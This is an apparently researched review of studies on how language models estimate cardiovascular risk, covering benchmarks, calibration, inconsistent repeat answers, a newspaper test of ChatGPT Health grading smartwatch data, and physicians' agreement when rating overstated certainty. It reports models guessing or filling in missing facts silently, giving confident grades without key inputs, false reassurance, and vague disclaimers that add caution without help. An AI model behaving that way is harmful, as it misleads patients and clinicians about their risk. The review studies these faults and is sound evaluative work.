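Two of the 30 notes did not mention whether the patient smoked. GPT-5 declined to classify these two patients in both languages, while eight of the other models classified every patient. Ferreira Santos and colleagues counted GPT-5's four abstentions as wrong answers, because the three cardiologists had assigned both patients a category. Excluding the abstentions raises GPT-5's accuracy from 58% to 63%.

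It isn't clear that GPT-5 should have been penalized for abstaining. Abstaining was unnecessary if the patient already had artery disease, because smoking could not change the risk category. But if the patient needed a SCORE2 calculation, smoking could well have changed the category, and the eight models that answered may have done so too soon. A benchmark that marks every abstention as an error does not distinguish between these cases, and training a model to do well on it would teach the model to guess.

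Eight physicians (three family physicians, three internists and two cardiologists) also classified the Portuguese notes. Their pooled agreement with the reference was 0.52, and individuals ranged from 0.15 to 0.93. Ferreira Santos and colleagues write that five of the eleven models equalled or exceeded the pooled figure, but their results table lists eight models at 0.52 or higher. The interval around the physicians' figure is wide (0.28 to 0.67), so most of the models could be somewhat better or worse than an average physician.

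Reaching that level is a modest achievement, given how much the physicians disagreed. The physicians also made safer mistakes, since none of them confused the lowest risk category with the highest, whereas six of the models did so at least once.

### Newer models

The models in the SCORE2 benchmark date from 2025 or earlier. *CardioBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested seven later models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on material from a hospital in Shanghai. One of its 13 tasks is risk scoring, with 149 items that the models answered without a calculator. The items use GRACE, for patients with a suspected or confirmed heart attack, and CHA₂DS₂-VASc and HAS-BLED, for the risks of stroke and bleeding in people with atrial fibrillation. None of them requires a ten-year risk estimate for prevention.

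The language models averaged 68.8 out of 100. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest, 17 points above the lowest-scoring model. Each result combines two marks and is not the share of correct scores. One mark is for covering specific points that cardiologists had listed in advance, and the other is for overall clinical quality. The quality mark was 24.7 points higher on average, so an answer could read as a competent assessment while leaving out facts that the cardiologists considered necessary. A reader who judges by fluency would trust such an answer too much.

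*CardioBench* is less informative about missing data because Li and colleagues removed cases in which the answer depended on unavailable information. It therefore did not test whether models could identify cases with too little information to calculate a score.

### Questions with almost no data

Patients rarely write anything as complete as a clinic note. In *Uncovering bias and variability in how large language models attribute cardiovascular risk*, Chan and Kwek (2025) wrote six prompts like those a member of the public might send, each with only one or two risk factors and no blood pressure. One described a 60-year-old with a history of depression and a year of atypical chest pain, and asked about the risk of coronary artery disease. They sent each prompt three times to GPT-4o mini, a small model, without specifying how precise the answer should be.

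In eight of the 18 answers, the model gave a risk of 10% to 20%, regardless of what the prompt described. It either gave no source or cited the Framingham calculator, which would not have produced that figure from the same details.

A range like this overstates certainty, even though it can look cautious, because it rules out any risk below 10% based on one or two facts. The 45-year-old non-smoker in the previous section, whose blood pressure and cholesterol were unknown, could have had a risk anywhere from 0.7% to 11.2%, and nearly all of that span is below the range that GPT-4o mini favoured. The model also filled in missing information without saying so. In four answers, it assumed that the patient was a man, although the prompt had not mentioned sex.

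Chan and Kwek rated only four of the 18 answers accurate, judging treatment advice as well as risk figures. Five answers, for example, gave a 20% risk as the threshold for starting a statin, while the guideline the researchers used sets it at 10%. This was a pilot study of six prompts and one small model, so the proportions may not hold for stronger models. Still, its prompts are closer than those in the other studies to what a worried person types, and the model could have asked for a blood pressure reading instead of giving a number.

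### Good ranking, wrong level

The studies described so far compared models' estimates with a calculator or expert opinion, but others compared them with what later happened to people. In *Evaluation of GPT-4 for 10-year cardiovascular risk prediction*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2024) turned the records of 47,468 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, into sentences and asked GPT-4 for each person's ten-year risk.

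GPT-4 ranked people by cardiovascular risk about as well as the established calculators. Ranking is usually measured by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who had an event received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In one study, GPT-4 scored 0.725, compared with 0.728 for the Framingham score and 0.733 for the Pooled Cohort Equations. In another study, with 5,718 Korean participants, all three scored between 0.66 and 0.68.

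*Can Large Language Models Logically Predict Myocardial Infarction?* (Zhi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports a weaker result from 690 UK Biobank participants. GPT-4's AUROC for heart attacks was 0.69, while conventional machine-learning models reached 0.76 to 0.79. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because nearly half of this smaller sample had a heart attack and GPT-4 had to choose a score from 0 to 10 instead of a percentage.

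The baseline table in the larger study gives a rough check of whether the percentages were right, which neither AUROC measures. It groups the British participants by GPT-4's estimate and reports how many in each group had a heart attack or stroke.

| GPT-4's category | People | GPT-4's median estimate | Pooled Cohort Equations, median | Had an event within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (under 10%) | 15,910 | 2.9% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
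| Moderate (10% to 20%) | 10,290 | 15.6% | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| High (over 20%) | 21,268 | 27.3% | 12.1% | 11.2% |

The groups are in the right order, but GPT-4's typical estimate was about 3.2 times the observed rate in the moderate group and 2.4 times in the high group. GPT-4 put 45% of the participants at high risk. The Framingham score also overestimated risk, with a median of 20.1% in the high group.

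This bias is in the opposite direction from the one in the SCORE2 benchmark. The two studies tested different models, and one compared the estimates with actual events while the other compared them with a calculator's output. A reader therefore can't correct a chatbot's estimate with a general rule such as adding two points.

Three models can rank people's risk equally well but give different estimates of how high that risk is. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same research group, demonstrated this. The researchers described 20,000 invented patients to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, collected ten estimates per patient from each model, and fitted a simple formula to each model's answers. They then applied the formulas to 357,113 UK Biobank participants, of whom 6.4% had an event within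 ten years.

| Formula fitted to | Ranking (C-index, similar to the AUROC) | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.736 | 13.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.740 | 11.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.732 | 7.9% |

The formulas rank people about equally well, but the average person's risk is nearly six points higher by the first formula than by the last. These formulas are smoothed versions of the models' answers, and all three models are now old. However, *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports similarly that two other models, tested across 31 datasets, often misjudged the absolute scale of a risk even when they ranked cases well.

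A patient's absolute risk matters more than how it compares with other people's, because the thresholds for treatments such as statins are set as percentages.

### Why ranking survives a missing input

Han and colleagues (2024) also tested GPT-4 with some of the inputs left out. Its AUROC fell only from 0.725 to 0.722 without cholesterol or triglyceride values, and was 0.715 after they removed blood pressure and body mass index. They conclude that GPT-4 is robust when data are scarce and might suit clinics that lack full datasets.

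That conclusion is fair for sorting a population, but it doesn't show that an estimate for one person is as certain without a cholesterol test as with one. The AUROC averages over all pairs of people, and in a group aged 40 to 69 most pairs differ in age, sex or smoking. A 66-year-old man who smokes will usually rank above a 43-year-old woman who doesn't, whether or not anyone has measured their cholesterol.

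AUROC can barely change when a calculator ignores an important risk factor. In a made-up example, 1,000 younger people have a risk of 2% and 1,000 older people have a risk of 10%, except that 50 people in each group have very high cholesterol, which doubles their risk to 4% or 20%. A calculator that uses both age and cholesterol has an AUROC of 0.69. One that uses only age gives every younger person a risk of 2.1% and every older person a risk of 10.5%, and its AUROC is 0.68.

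The loss of 0.01 is the average effect over everyone. For a younger person with very high cholesterol, the estimate is 2.1%, about half the true risk of 4%. The low category in the 2026 American guideline ends at 3%, so the estimate puts this person at low risk when their true risk is borderline. Without a test, neither they nor their physician can tell that they are one of the 50. The estimate is still well calibrated for the younger group as a whole.

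The prompt asked only for a percentage, so GPT-4 could not point this out. The study therefore can't show whether the model would have expressed more doubt when it had less information. A model that answers "2%" in both situations would keep almost all of its AUROC, so a test of ranking would not reveal the fault.

### The same patient, asked again

A risk equation always returns the same figure for the same inputs, but a language model may not, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. Developers control the degree of randomness with a setting called temperature. Han and colleagues had GPT-4 estimate the risk of 2,000 participants five times at each of several temperatures. At the temperature they preferred, 0.4, the standard deviation of a person's five estimates averaged 18% of their mean. For someone with an estimated risk of about 10%, that is a standard deviation of about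 1.8 percentage points.

Reducing the randomness made the answers more consistent but coarser, with many clustered around round numbers such as 10% and 20%, which are also the thresholds the researchers used to sort people into categories. For the main results, Han and colleagues averaged five answers per person, so the AUROC of 0.725 applies to that average and not to the noisier estimate a patient gets by asking once.

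Heston and Lewis (2024), in *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain*, tested estimates of short-term risk instead. They generated 10,000 simulated patients from the items of the HEART score and another 10,000 from TIMI, a similar seven-item score, and had ChatGPT-4 rate each set in five sessions. The ratings correlated closely with the real scores (0.93 for HEART and 0.90 for TIMI) but differed from them in 48% of HEART cases and 45% of TIMI cases. Of the patients ChatGPT-4 rated as low risk, 24% were at moderate or high risk according to the HEART score.

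The method accounts for some of this. ChatGPT-4 received the patients as a data file and gave each item its own weight, which changed between sessions. Recent aspirin use, for example, adds one point in TIMI, but ChatGPT-4 treated it as raising the risk in four sessions and lowering it in the fifth. So the study tested five improvised formulas against a published one, rather than testing 50,000 separate judgements about patients.

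ChatGPT-4's ratings varied most in the middle of the scale. At a HEART score of 5, their standard deviation was 0.80, about twice that at a score of 1. Some of this is unavoidable, because a patient with no points or all the points gets the same total under any set of weights. But physicians most need a score for patients in the middle. In Cardiovascular Business' *ChatGPT struggles to evaluate heart risk*, Heston describes ChatGPT rating identical data as low risk, then intermediate, and occasionally high.

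A language model can be consistent and still be wrong. Chan and Kwek collected three rounds of answers with the temperature set to zero. The quality ratings agreed almost perfectly across rounds (0.95, where 1 is complete agreement), but most of the answers were inaccurate. Repeating a question can show that a model's estimate is unstable, but getting the same figure twice is not evidence that it is right.

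## What do physicians object to in these assessments?

Researchers can find a model's errors by comparing many of its answers with a risk calculator's results or with patients' later heart attacks. A physician who reads a single answer has to judge from its text whether it claims too much. Few studies have asked physicians to do this for cardiovascular risk. Most recorded objections from physicians concern related uses of language models, such as heart-failure tools, general questions about the heart and summaries of smartwatch data.

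### Few studies ask physicians about certainty

In the systematic review *Applications of large language models in cardiovascular disease*, 54% of the studies concern cardiovascular risk factors and prevention.

Raters in cardiology studies usually judge other qualities, though. *Large Language Models in Cardiology*, another systematic review, lists studies whose raters marked answers as adequate, reliable, appropriate or comprehensible. Hillmann and colleagues, for example, put 25 questions about implanted heart devices to ChatGPT-4. They judged 22 of the answers appropriate and all 25 comprehensible, although 13 were missing content. At least ten of the answers judged appropriate were therefore incomplete, but these counts don't show whether the incomplete answers sounded complete.

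In *LLM-Augmented Symptom Analysis for Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction* (2025), three cardiologists each read 20 symptom descriptions along with the system's label of high or low cardiovascular risk. They scored the labels from 1 to 5 for plausibility, clarity and clinical actionability, and the average score was 4.3.

An answer could score well on all three of those qualities even if the patient's data don't justify its certainty. For example, "low risk" is a plausible and clear label for the 45-year-old non-smoker whose blood pressure and cholesterol nobody has measured, and he can act on it by doing nothing. A form that rewards clarity may even give the firmer of two answers a higher score.

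In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, subspecialist cardiologists judged general cardiologists' responses, some prepared with help from AMIE, Google's medical language model. They found errors in 13.1% of the assisted responses and 24.3% of the unassisted ones, and missing content in 17.8% and 37.4%, respectively. They also looked for unnecessary content, faulty reasoning and bias. An overstated conclusion might have counted as an error or as missing content, but here too the percentages don't separate it from other faults.

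The choice of items matters because physicians judge differently when they use their own criteria. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 37 participants to evaluate analyses of nine cases from several specialties, and warned that such judgements are inconsistent and unreliable without standard criteria.

### Overconfident advice in a heart-failure tool

One evaluation of a tool for heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly, does list overconfidence as a fault. In *Cost-Aware Prediction (CAP)*, Yu, Dippel and colleagues (2025) used the records of 30,021 Swedish patients to build and test a conventional machine-learning model that predicts death within a year. GPT-4.1 then explained each prediction and advised the clinician how to act on it.

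A clinician on the development team reviewed these texts for ten invented patients, using a list of eleven kinds of fault. The five most common were "overly confident imperative advice" (with words such as "shall" and "must"), overreaching medical terms, unrealistic recommendations, unsolicited advice, and overbearing instructions about minor details. Yu and colleagues give no count for each fault, so readers can't calculate how often the advice was overconfident.

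The reviewer also scored the texts from 1 to 5.

| What GPT-4.1 had to do | Reliability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how certain the prediction is | 4.70 | 4.20 |
| Explain the costs and benefits | 4.00 | 2.10 |
| Suggest how to reduce the uncertainty | 3.60 | 2.30 |
| Suggest how to reduce future risks | 2.60 | 1.70 |

The reviewer objected mainly to GPT-4.1's advice, and only indirectly to the risk estimate. To explain how certain a prediction was, GPT-4.1 had the predicted risk and the machine-learning model's record of right and wrong predictions near that level, so it mostly had to describe numbers that had already been calculated. Its accuracy ratings fell when it had to discuss consequences or make recommendations, and the reviewer said its suggestions for reducing uncertainty were sometimes overconfident and partly unsubstantiated.

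Two specialists from outside the team, one in emergency medicine and one in cardiology, were less critical. After each of the same ten patients, they answered questions, including whether the tool had made them feel falsely reassured. They said it had not and that it stayed suitably cautious. They also liked its suggestions for reducing uncertainty, though these were sometimes too generic for complicated patients.

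GPT-4.1's summary for one of the ten patients could support either opinion. The patient is 86, and his blood oxygen saturation is 85%, which is dangerously low. GPT-4.1 was given his predicted risk of 0.1, well under the tool's threshold of 0.24 for high risk. The summary called his clinical profile "reassuring", but two sentences later it recommended close monitoring because of his unexplained low oxygen. A clinician who stopped reading at "reassuring" would miss that recommendation.

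Some values in the ten profiles were also substitutes for missing measurements, a problem that no change in wording could have fixed. Eight of the ten patients have a body mass index of exactly 26.5, the median of the whole cohort, which suggests that this was the substitute value. The prompt for the 86-year-old lists it among his measured values without marking it. GPT-4.1 could hardly warn about missing measurements that the researchers had replaced before giving it the data.

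### An F for heart health

The most detailed objections to a consumer product come from a newspaper test in January 2026. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, tried ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT that can read fitness data and medical records. The Philadelphia Inquirer published his account as *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*.

Fowler gave ChatGPT ten years of Apple Watch data, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. When he first asked for recommendations and red flags, it advised him to see his doctor about a "notable increase" in his resting heart rate and congratulated him on his sleep and activity. Then he asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity, and it gave him an F.

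When he asked whether he really deserved a failing grade, ChatGPT qualified the grades, describing them as "a blunt, heuristic readout from device-only data," and offered a more useful score if he connected his medical records. He connected them, asked for an A-to-F grade for his cardiovascular health over the decade, and got a D. As he kept repeating the question, the grade varied between F and B.

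Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gave him a C from his Apple Health data. When he repeated the question, its grades ranged from C to B−.

Fowler sent ChatGPT's report to his doctor, who disagreed with the F grade. The doctor considered Fowler's risk of a heart attack so low that his insurance probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test to disprove the grade. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research who studies AI in medicine, called the analysis "baseless" and said the product was not ready to give medical advice.

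Their objections become clearer when the information behind the grades is set beside the information that a risk calculator needs.

| Information | What the chatbots did with it | Why that matters |
|---|---|---|
| VO₂ max, the most oxygen the body can use during exercise | ChatGPT based much of its negative verdict on it, and Claude graded it D+ | The watch only estimates it, and independent researchers found the estimates 13% too low on average |
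| Heart-rate variability | ChatGPT emphasized it | Topol considers it too imprecise to be the main basis of a judgement |
| Resting heart rate | ChatGPT treated its changes as a clear signal | The readings shifted sharply whenever Fowler bought a new watch |
| Blood pressure and cholesterol | ChatGPT had them once he connected his records, but sometimes left recent blood tests out of its analysis | All the main risk calculators use them |
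| Age and sex | ChatGPT repeatedly forgot them between conversations | All the main risk calculators use them |
| Lipoprotein(a) | Neither chatbot suggested measuring it | Fowler's doctor ordered the test |

Fowler's account does not mention smoking, diabetes or kidney function, which PREVENT also requires.

An estimate of fitness has some value, because less fit people have more heart disease. But measuring VO₂ max properly takes a treadmill and a mask. If the watch reads 13% low, a true value of 40 appears as about 35, and a chatbot that accepts the 35 will rate the wearer's heart health too low. None of the four calculators described earlier uses VO₂ max.

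The F and the later D were flawed for different reasons. ChatGPT gave the F without any blood pressure or cholesterol values, which was too early to commit to a grade. It had both when it gave the D, but it put too much weight on the watch data.

A letter grade is also harder to check than a percentage. Researchers can check an 8% ten-year risk by following similar people for ten years. An F for heart health has no stated outcome or period, so nobody could say what would have to happen to Fowler for the grade to be correct.

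ChatGPT described the limits of its evidence as soon as Fowler protested, so it evidently could have started with them. The same data would have supported an answer such as "Your watch suggests that your fitness may be below average. It can't show your risk of a heart attack, which depends largely on your age, blood pressure, cholesterol and whether you smoke." A user who never challenged the F would not have learned that it was based only on data from a watch.

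Some of the physicians' criticism is about accuracy more than certainty. Fowler's doctor thought the grade was wrong. The closest thing to a complaint about certainty comes from Topol. *ChatGPT, Claude Clash With Doctors Over Apple Health Data* (Ticong, 2026), a trade-press summary of the test, reports his view that the chatbots placed undue confidence in data that physicians usually treat with caution. This is a journalist's paraphrase, but it fits Topol's remark to Fowler that heart-rate variability should not be the "main driver" of an assessment.

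Topol also objected to the changing grades, which he called "totally unacceptable". He expected them to frighten some healthy people and falsely reassure some unhealthy ones. Fowler asked why the chatbots had not declined to grade him. Both were able to decline, since they refused to estimate the age at which he might die.

OpenAI said it could not reproduce the wild swings. It said ChatGPT might weigh connected data sources slightly differently between conversations, and that it was working to make responses more stable before a wider release. Anthropic said that chatbots' outputs inherently vary, that it had no separate version of Claude for health, and that Claude could offer only general context for health data. Both companies said their products were not designed for clinical assessments and carried disclaimers to that effect.

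Despite the disclaimers about the product's purpose, someone who uploads ten years of personal data and receives an F will take it as a judgment of their own heart health. However, Fowler had asked for a "simple" score, which leaves no room to express doubt, and a chatbot that tends to comply with requests will supply one. Most patients don't ask for a letter grade, so the test may have produced more overstatement than an ordinary question would.

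The test also covers only one man's experience with two products, at a time when ChatGPT Health was open only to people from a waiting list. His doctor considered him at low risk, so the test could reveal false alarms but not false reassurance. It shows that such answers occurred, but not how often.

### Missing questions and broad disclaimers

Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) report on a larger set of answers in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model small enough to run on a single workstation, to satisfy written criteria for good medical answers. A practising clinician then reviewed its responses to 56 heart-related prompts. The topics included heart attacks, irregular heartbeats, high blood pressure, medication and prevention, so only some of the answers could have concerned a person's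 future risk.

The clinician rated patient communication highest, at 4.05 out of 5, followed by clinical correctness at 3.84. Context awareness scored lowest, at 2.64. Ahmadi and colleagues link this low score to language models' known tendency to answer directly, without expressing uncertainty or asking for missing information.

| Fault | Answers, out of 56 |
|---|---|
| Did not ask for clinical context | 9 |
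| Overly broad disclaimer | 5 |
| Missed emergency referral | 5 |
| False reassurance | 4 |

The clinician flagged only one incorrect fact in the 56 answers, but 22 answers were not fully acceptable, and eight could have led to serious or life-threatening harm if someone had acted on them without further medical input. An answer made up of true statements can still be unsafe for the person who asked, because whether it applies to them depends on facts the model never prompted them to provide.

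A missing question is a fault only when the reply could change the advice, so the nine answers without a question should not all be counted as overstated certainty. Advice to call an ambulance for crushing chest pain, for example, should not wait for a question about cholesterol. False reassurance is closer to the complaint about certainty. It appeared in four of the 56 answers, or 7%, with a 95% interval from roughly 3% to 17%. Because there was only one reviewer, the interval does not account for the possibility that another clinician would have picked different answers.

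The clinician also objected to the five broad disclaimers, as too much caution of an unhelpful sort. "This is not medical advice, please consult a doctor" fits every answer, so the reader can't learn from it which fact is missing or how much it matters. It can also accompany a verdict that is far too firm, as the companies' disclaimers did in Fowler's case. "I don't know your blood pressure, and a high reading would put you in a higher category" is about as long and far more useful.

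Patients with several conditions are probably harmed most when a model fails to account for context. *ChatGPT in Public Cardiovascular Healthcare* compared ChatGPT's diagnostic suggestions with clinicians' records and found that the two often agreed in simple situations, such as isolated chest pain in a low-risk person. When patients had atypical symptoms or several illnesses at once, ChatGPT frequently failed to rank the possible diagnoses sensibly. The task was diagnosis rather than risk estimation, but an unusual combination of conditions also makes a standard risk estimate less reliable.

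### Objections to summaries of patients' data

Language models can also overstate what a patient's data show, even before anyone estimates a risk. In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data*, Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 professionals in cardiac rehabilitation and physical-activity counselling. Each had reviewed a year of data on activity, blood pressure, sleep and sitting time for six invented patients at moderate to very high cardiovascular risk. For three of the patients, the charts came with summaries written by a language model.

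Fifteen of the 16 participants found the summaries valuable, mainly because they condensed a large amount of data into something readable. But one participant noticed that a summary had assigned a stage of high blood pressure to a patient whose readings were below the cut-off. The researchers later generated 35 new summaries for the same patients and compared the averages in them with the data. The typical error was under 1%, and the mean error was about 4%. The arithmetic was generally sound, but the label that a busy reader would remember could be wrong. Some answers in the SCORE2 benchmark also gave a risk category that contradicted the percentage beside it.

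Another participant worried that the summary carried no warning of possible mistakes, and she wanted at least a notice that AI had written it. A colleague suggested linking each statement to the chart behind it, so that clicking on "average 6.7 hours" of sleep would show the nights included in the average. Links are the better remedy for overstated certainty because they let readers check which statements to trust, whereas a general notice lowers trust in all of them equally.

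Several participants feared that they or their colleagues would come to trust the summaries blindly. One said he would rely on AI for averages but probably not for correlations, such as whether blood pressure rose in weeks with less exercise. The participants' ratings offer limited support for the fear of blind trust. Those who trusted a summary more also felt more confident in the activity plan they made afterwards (correlation 0.46), but average confidence across participants was almost the same with summaries (4.38 out of 5) as without them (4.27). These professionals were working on exercise plans, and the prototype gave neither risk estimates nor medical recommendations.

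*Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether physicians mind when important inputs are missing. Gemini 3 Flash wrote three health summaries for each of 31 real people. One used only demographic details and daily figures from a wearable device. Another also used facts such as whether the person had high blood pressure or high blood fats. The third used predictions of such facts from SensorFM, a model that infers them from the wearable data.

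Four physicians in internal and family medicine rated every summary on five qualities, for a total of 1,860 ratings: use of context, personalization, justifiability, relevance and potential for harm. They did not know which information Gemini had received but could see each person's blood test results. They gave lower ratings on all five qualities to summaries based only on demographics and wearable data. This agrees with the objections to Fowler's first grade.

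Physicians' ratings did not differ significantly between answers based on predicted facts and answers based on actual ones, although the predictions were often weak. In a separate test, a simple predictor built on SensorFM had an AUROC of only 0.67 for high blood fats, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Narayanswamy and colleagues take the similar ratings as a sign that SensorFM's predictions are good enough to be useful. They may be good enough for a general health summary, but physicians may also approve of an answer because it refers to the right risk factors, even when a model has guessed them.

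The four physicians' ratings showed no agreement on justifiability, the quality closest to overstated certainty. The study therefore can't show which summaries contained stronger claims than the data allowed.

### Signs of overstated certainty in a single answer

These objections suggest five signs of overstated certainty that a reader can look for in an answer about cardiovascular risk. An answer can show any of these signs and still be justified.

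| Sign | Evidence that clinicians care about it | When it is not a fault |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict without key inputs | Fowler's F came from watch data alone, and physicians in Narayanswamy and colleagues' study preferred summaries with more medical context | The conclusion is determinable without the missing inputs |
| A weak proxy treated as a measurement | Topol objected to the role of heart-rate variability in the grade | The answer calls the value an estimate and gives it little weight |
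| A precise figure with no source | A professional in Pakianathan and colleagues' study wanted links to the underlying data, and Chan and Kwek criticized risk figures without a source | The reader can reproduce the figure from a calculator and inputs named elsewhere in the answer |
| No question asked | The clinician in Ahmadi and colleagues' study noted it in nine of 56 answers | The reply could not change the advice, as in an emergency |
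| No statement of what would change the conclusion | Specialists in Yu and colleagues' study valued suggestions for reducing uncertainty | No plausible new information would change it |

The evidence is stronger for some signs than for others. Clinicians complained explicitly about missing context and weak data from a watch, but not about answers that failed to mention what would change their conclusions. The evidence for that sign comes from what clinicians praised and from Fowler's doctor, who responded to the question of heart health by ordering another blood test. No one has yet tested the five signs together as a checklist.

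Suppose a chatbot tells the 45-year-old non-smoker, "Your smartwatch data are excellent. Your ten-year risk of a heart attack is 1.4%, so you have nothing to worry about." This answer shows all five signs. The chatbot has no blood pressure or cholesterol values and uses fitness data instead. It names no calculator for the 1.4%, asks him no questions, and does not mention that a test could change the result.

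A better answer would be "Your risk is probably low, but I can't calculate it yet. Do you know your blood pressure and cholesterol? If both are very high, your ten-year risk could be above 10% on the PREVENT calculator." This gives him a reason to have both measured.

The five signs don't show whether a figure is right. A model can name PREVENT, list every input and explain what would change the result, yet still miscalculate. A physician who finds none of the signs should still run the numbers through the calculator before prescribing.

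## How reliably do doctors and patients notice overstated certainty?

The five signs come from a few clinicians' comments on a few answers, and other physicians might not have objected to the same answers. Physicians' objections can serve as a measure of overstated certainty only if different physicians object to the same things and don't miss too many overstated claims. It also matters whether readers who miss an overstated claim act on it. Most of the studies in this section concern medical questions, one used geography trivia, and none used answers about ten-year risk.

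### Agreement between raters

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of answers on which two raters give the same verdict, but it looks too good when a fault is rare. Suppose two physicians each read the same 100 answers and each flag 10 as overstated, but only two of the flagged answers are the same. They disagree on 16 answers and agree on 84, which sounds respectable. Yet two people who each flagged 10 answers at random would agree on about 82. Kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

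(0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

Krippendorff's alpha does much the same for any number of raters.

Percent agreement and kappa can give very different impressions of how well raters agree. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, raters agreed on the clinical-risk score for 98.2% of 110 answers to questions from vascular and surgical patients, but weighted kappa was only 0.49, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 1. The score was the same for nearly all the answers, so the study could hardly show whether the raters could tell a risky answer from a safe one.

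Physicians agree fairly well about things they can point to in the text. Two doctors who rated the disclaimers and referral advice in four models' answers had a kappa between 0.58 and 0.76 in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. Physicians agree less on broader judgements of quality. Nine who assessed AI-written discharge notes with a standard form reached an alpha of only 0.33 in *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*. Certainty is probably among the harder things to rate, because the physician must compare the wording with what the data would support.

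### A label for incorrect certainty

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected 541 chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, including 140 from a prompt designed to introduce a factual error. They divided each answer into short sections, and raters could mark a section "certainty incorrect" if its level of certainty "over or underestimates the truth behind the claim". The example in the instructions is a statement that normal body temperature is always 98.6°F, although people's temperatures vary.

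This label is broader than overstated certainty because it also covers understated certainty. It overlaps with the labels for misjudged danger and misjudged urgency. If a chatbot tells someone with chest pain not to worry, a rater could reasonably choose any of the three.

For their analysis, Cecil and Freedman merged these labels with factual mistakes into a single verdict of error or no error. They don't separately report the number of certainty errors or the level of agreement about them, so their results apply to certainty only indirectly.

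The first-round raters were medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers. On the merged verdict, pairs of raters agreed 85% of the time, but alpha was only about 0.15. The raters all agreed that 1,741 sections contained a medical claim to check, but they unanimously found an error in only six of those sections.

Cecil and Freedman then asked general practitioners to decide whether 834 sections contained errors. The raters had disagreed with one another or with GPT-5, which had also looked for errors, on most of these sections. Two physicians reviewed each of 114 sections and agreed on 81% of them. Alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.05 because the physicians found errors in most sections and would often have agreed by chance.

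A single reader also misses most errors. Individual first-round raters caught 21% of the sections that the physicians ruled faulty. Medical professionals caught 12%, students 22% and AI researchers 37%. The ranking is uncertain because the groups read different sections. A plausible explanation for it is that students and researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while medical professionals could rely on what they already knew.

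These figures may exaggerate how much the raters missed. The physicians who ruled on each supposed error could read earlier comments describing it, and in 8% of cases they changed their verdict from "no error" to "error" after doing so. Some of those comments may have been persuasive but wrong.

Raters' overall impressions were no more reliable. Most of the longer answers they gave the top score for accuracy had an error in at least one section. Patients usually read an answer as a whole too, so they can easily miss one overconfident sentence among many correct ones.

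### Why physicians disagree

Physicians disagree most often when information is missing, which is also when a model can most easily overstate its certainty. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's replies met set criteria in HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases overall.

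| Cases | Share with disagreement |
|---|---|
| Criteria about hedging | 19.2% |
| Criteria about emergency referrals | 25.8% |
| Criteria about asking for context | 30.0% |
| Conversations with no uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Conversations where medical knowledge itself is uncertain | 13.4% |
| Conversations with missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Of the seven groups of criteria, physicians disagreed least about hedging, which suggests that they can judge it fairly consistently when given written criteria. But these percentages are not corrected for chance agreement, so the low figure may partly reflect how often replies met the hedging criteria.

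The lower half of the table shows that physicians disagreed no more often about questions that medicine can't yet answer than about clear ones, but twice as often when the conversation left something out. An unmeasured blood pressure is one such gap. Physicians who read an answer telling the 45-year-old non-smoker "low risk" may each assume a different blood pressure, and then disagree about whether the answer was too certain.

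Consistent differences between strict and lenient raters explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so choosing different physicians would do little to reduce disagreement. Missing context doesn't explain most of the disagreement either. Only two physicians voted in 94% of cases, so a disagreement usually left no majority.

*AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the urgency of a medical problem, uses physicians' agreement to separate clear cases from ambiguous ones. It can then check whether a model's answers reflect the physicians' uncertainty. A test with only one accepted answer per case may mark a firm answer to an ambiguous case as right.

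### A second look at cardiac-surgery answers

Physicians become more critical of an answer once they can check it against something. In *Human and AI collaboration failures and model performance gaps in cardiac surgery* (Leon, Feng and colleagues, 2026), senior cardiac surgeons wrote 15 complex scenarios, each with a reference answer. A separate group of senior surgeons rated five language models' responses before seeing the reference answers and could revise their ratings afterwards.

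The surgeons changed 7.57% of the ratings from approval to disapproval and 2.59% the other way. Leon and colleagues call the main problem overacceptance, meaning that the surgeons failed to notice flaws on first reading.

On their second look, the surgeons also had an answer key, and some may have marked down a response merely because it differed from the key. The percentages are shares of all ratings rather than of flawed responses, so they don't show what fraction of the flaws the surgeons first missed. They also don't separate overstated certainty from other faults.

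A physician who reads a chatbot's risk estimate in a clinic has no answer key unless they run a calculator first.

### Do clinicians' edits show that drafts are overconfident?

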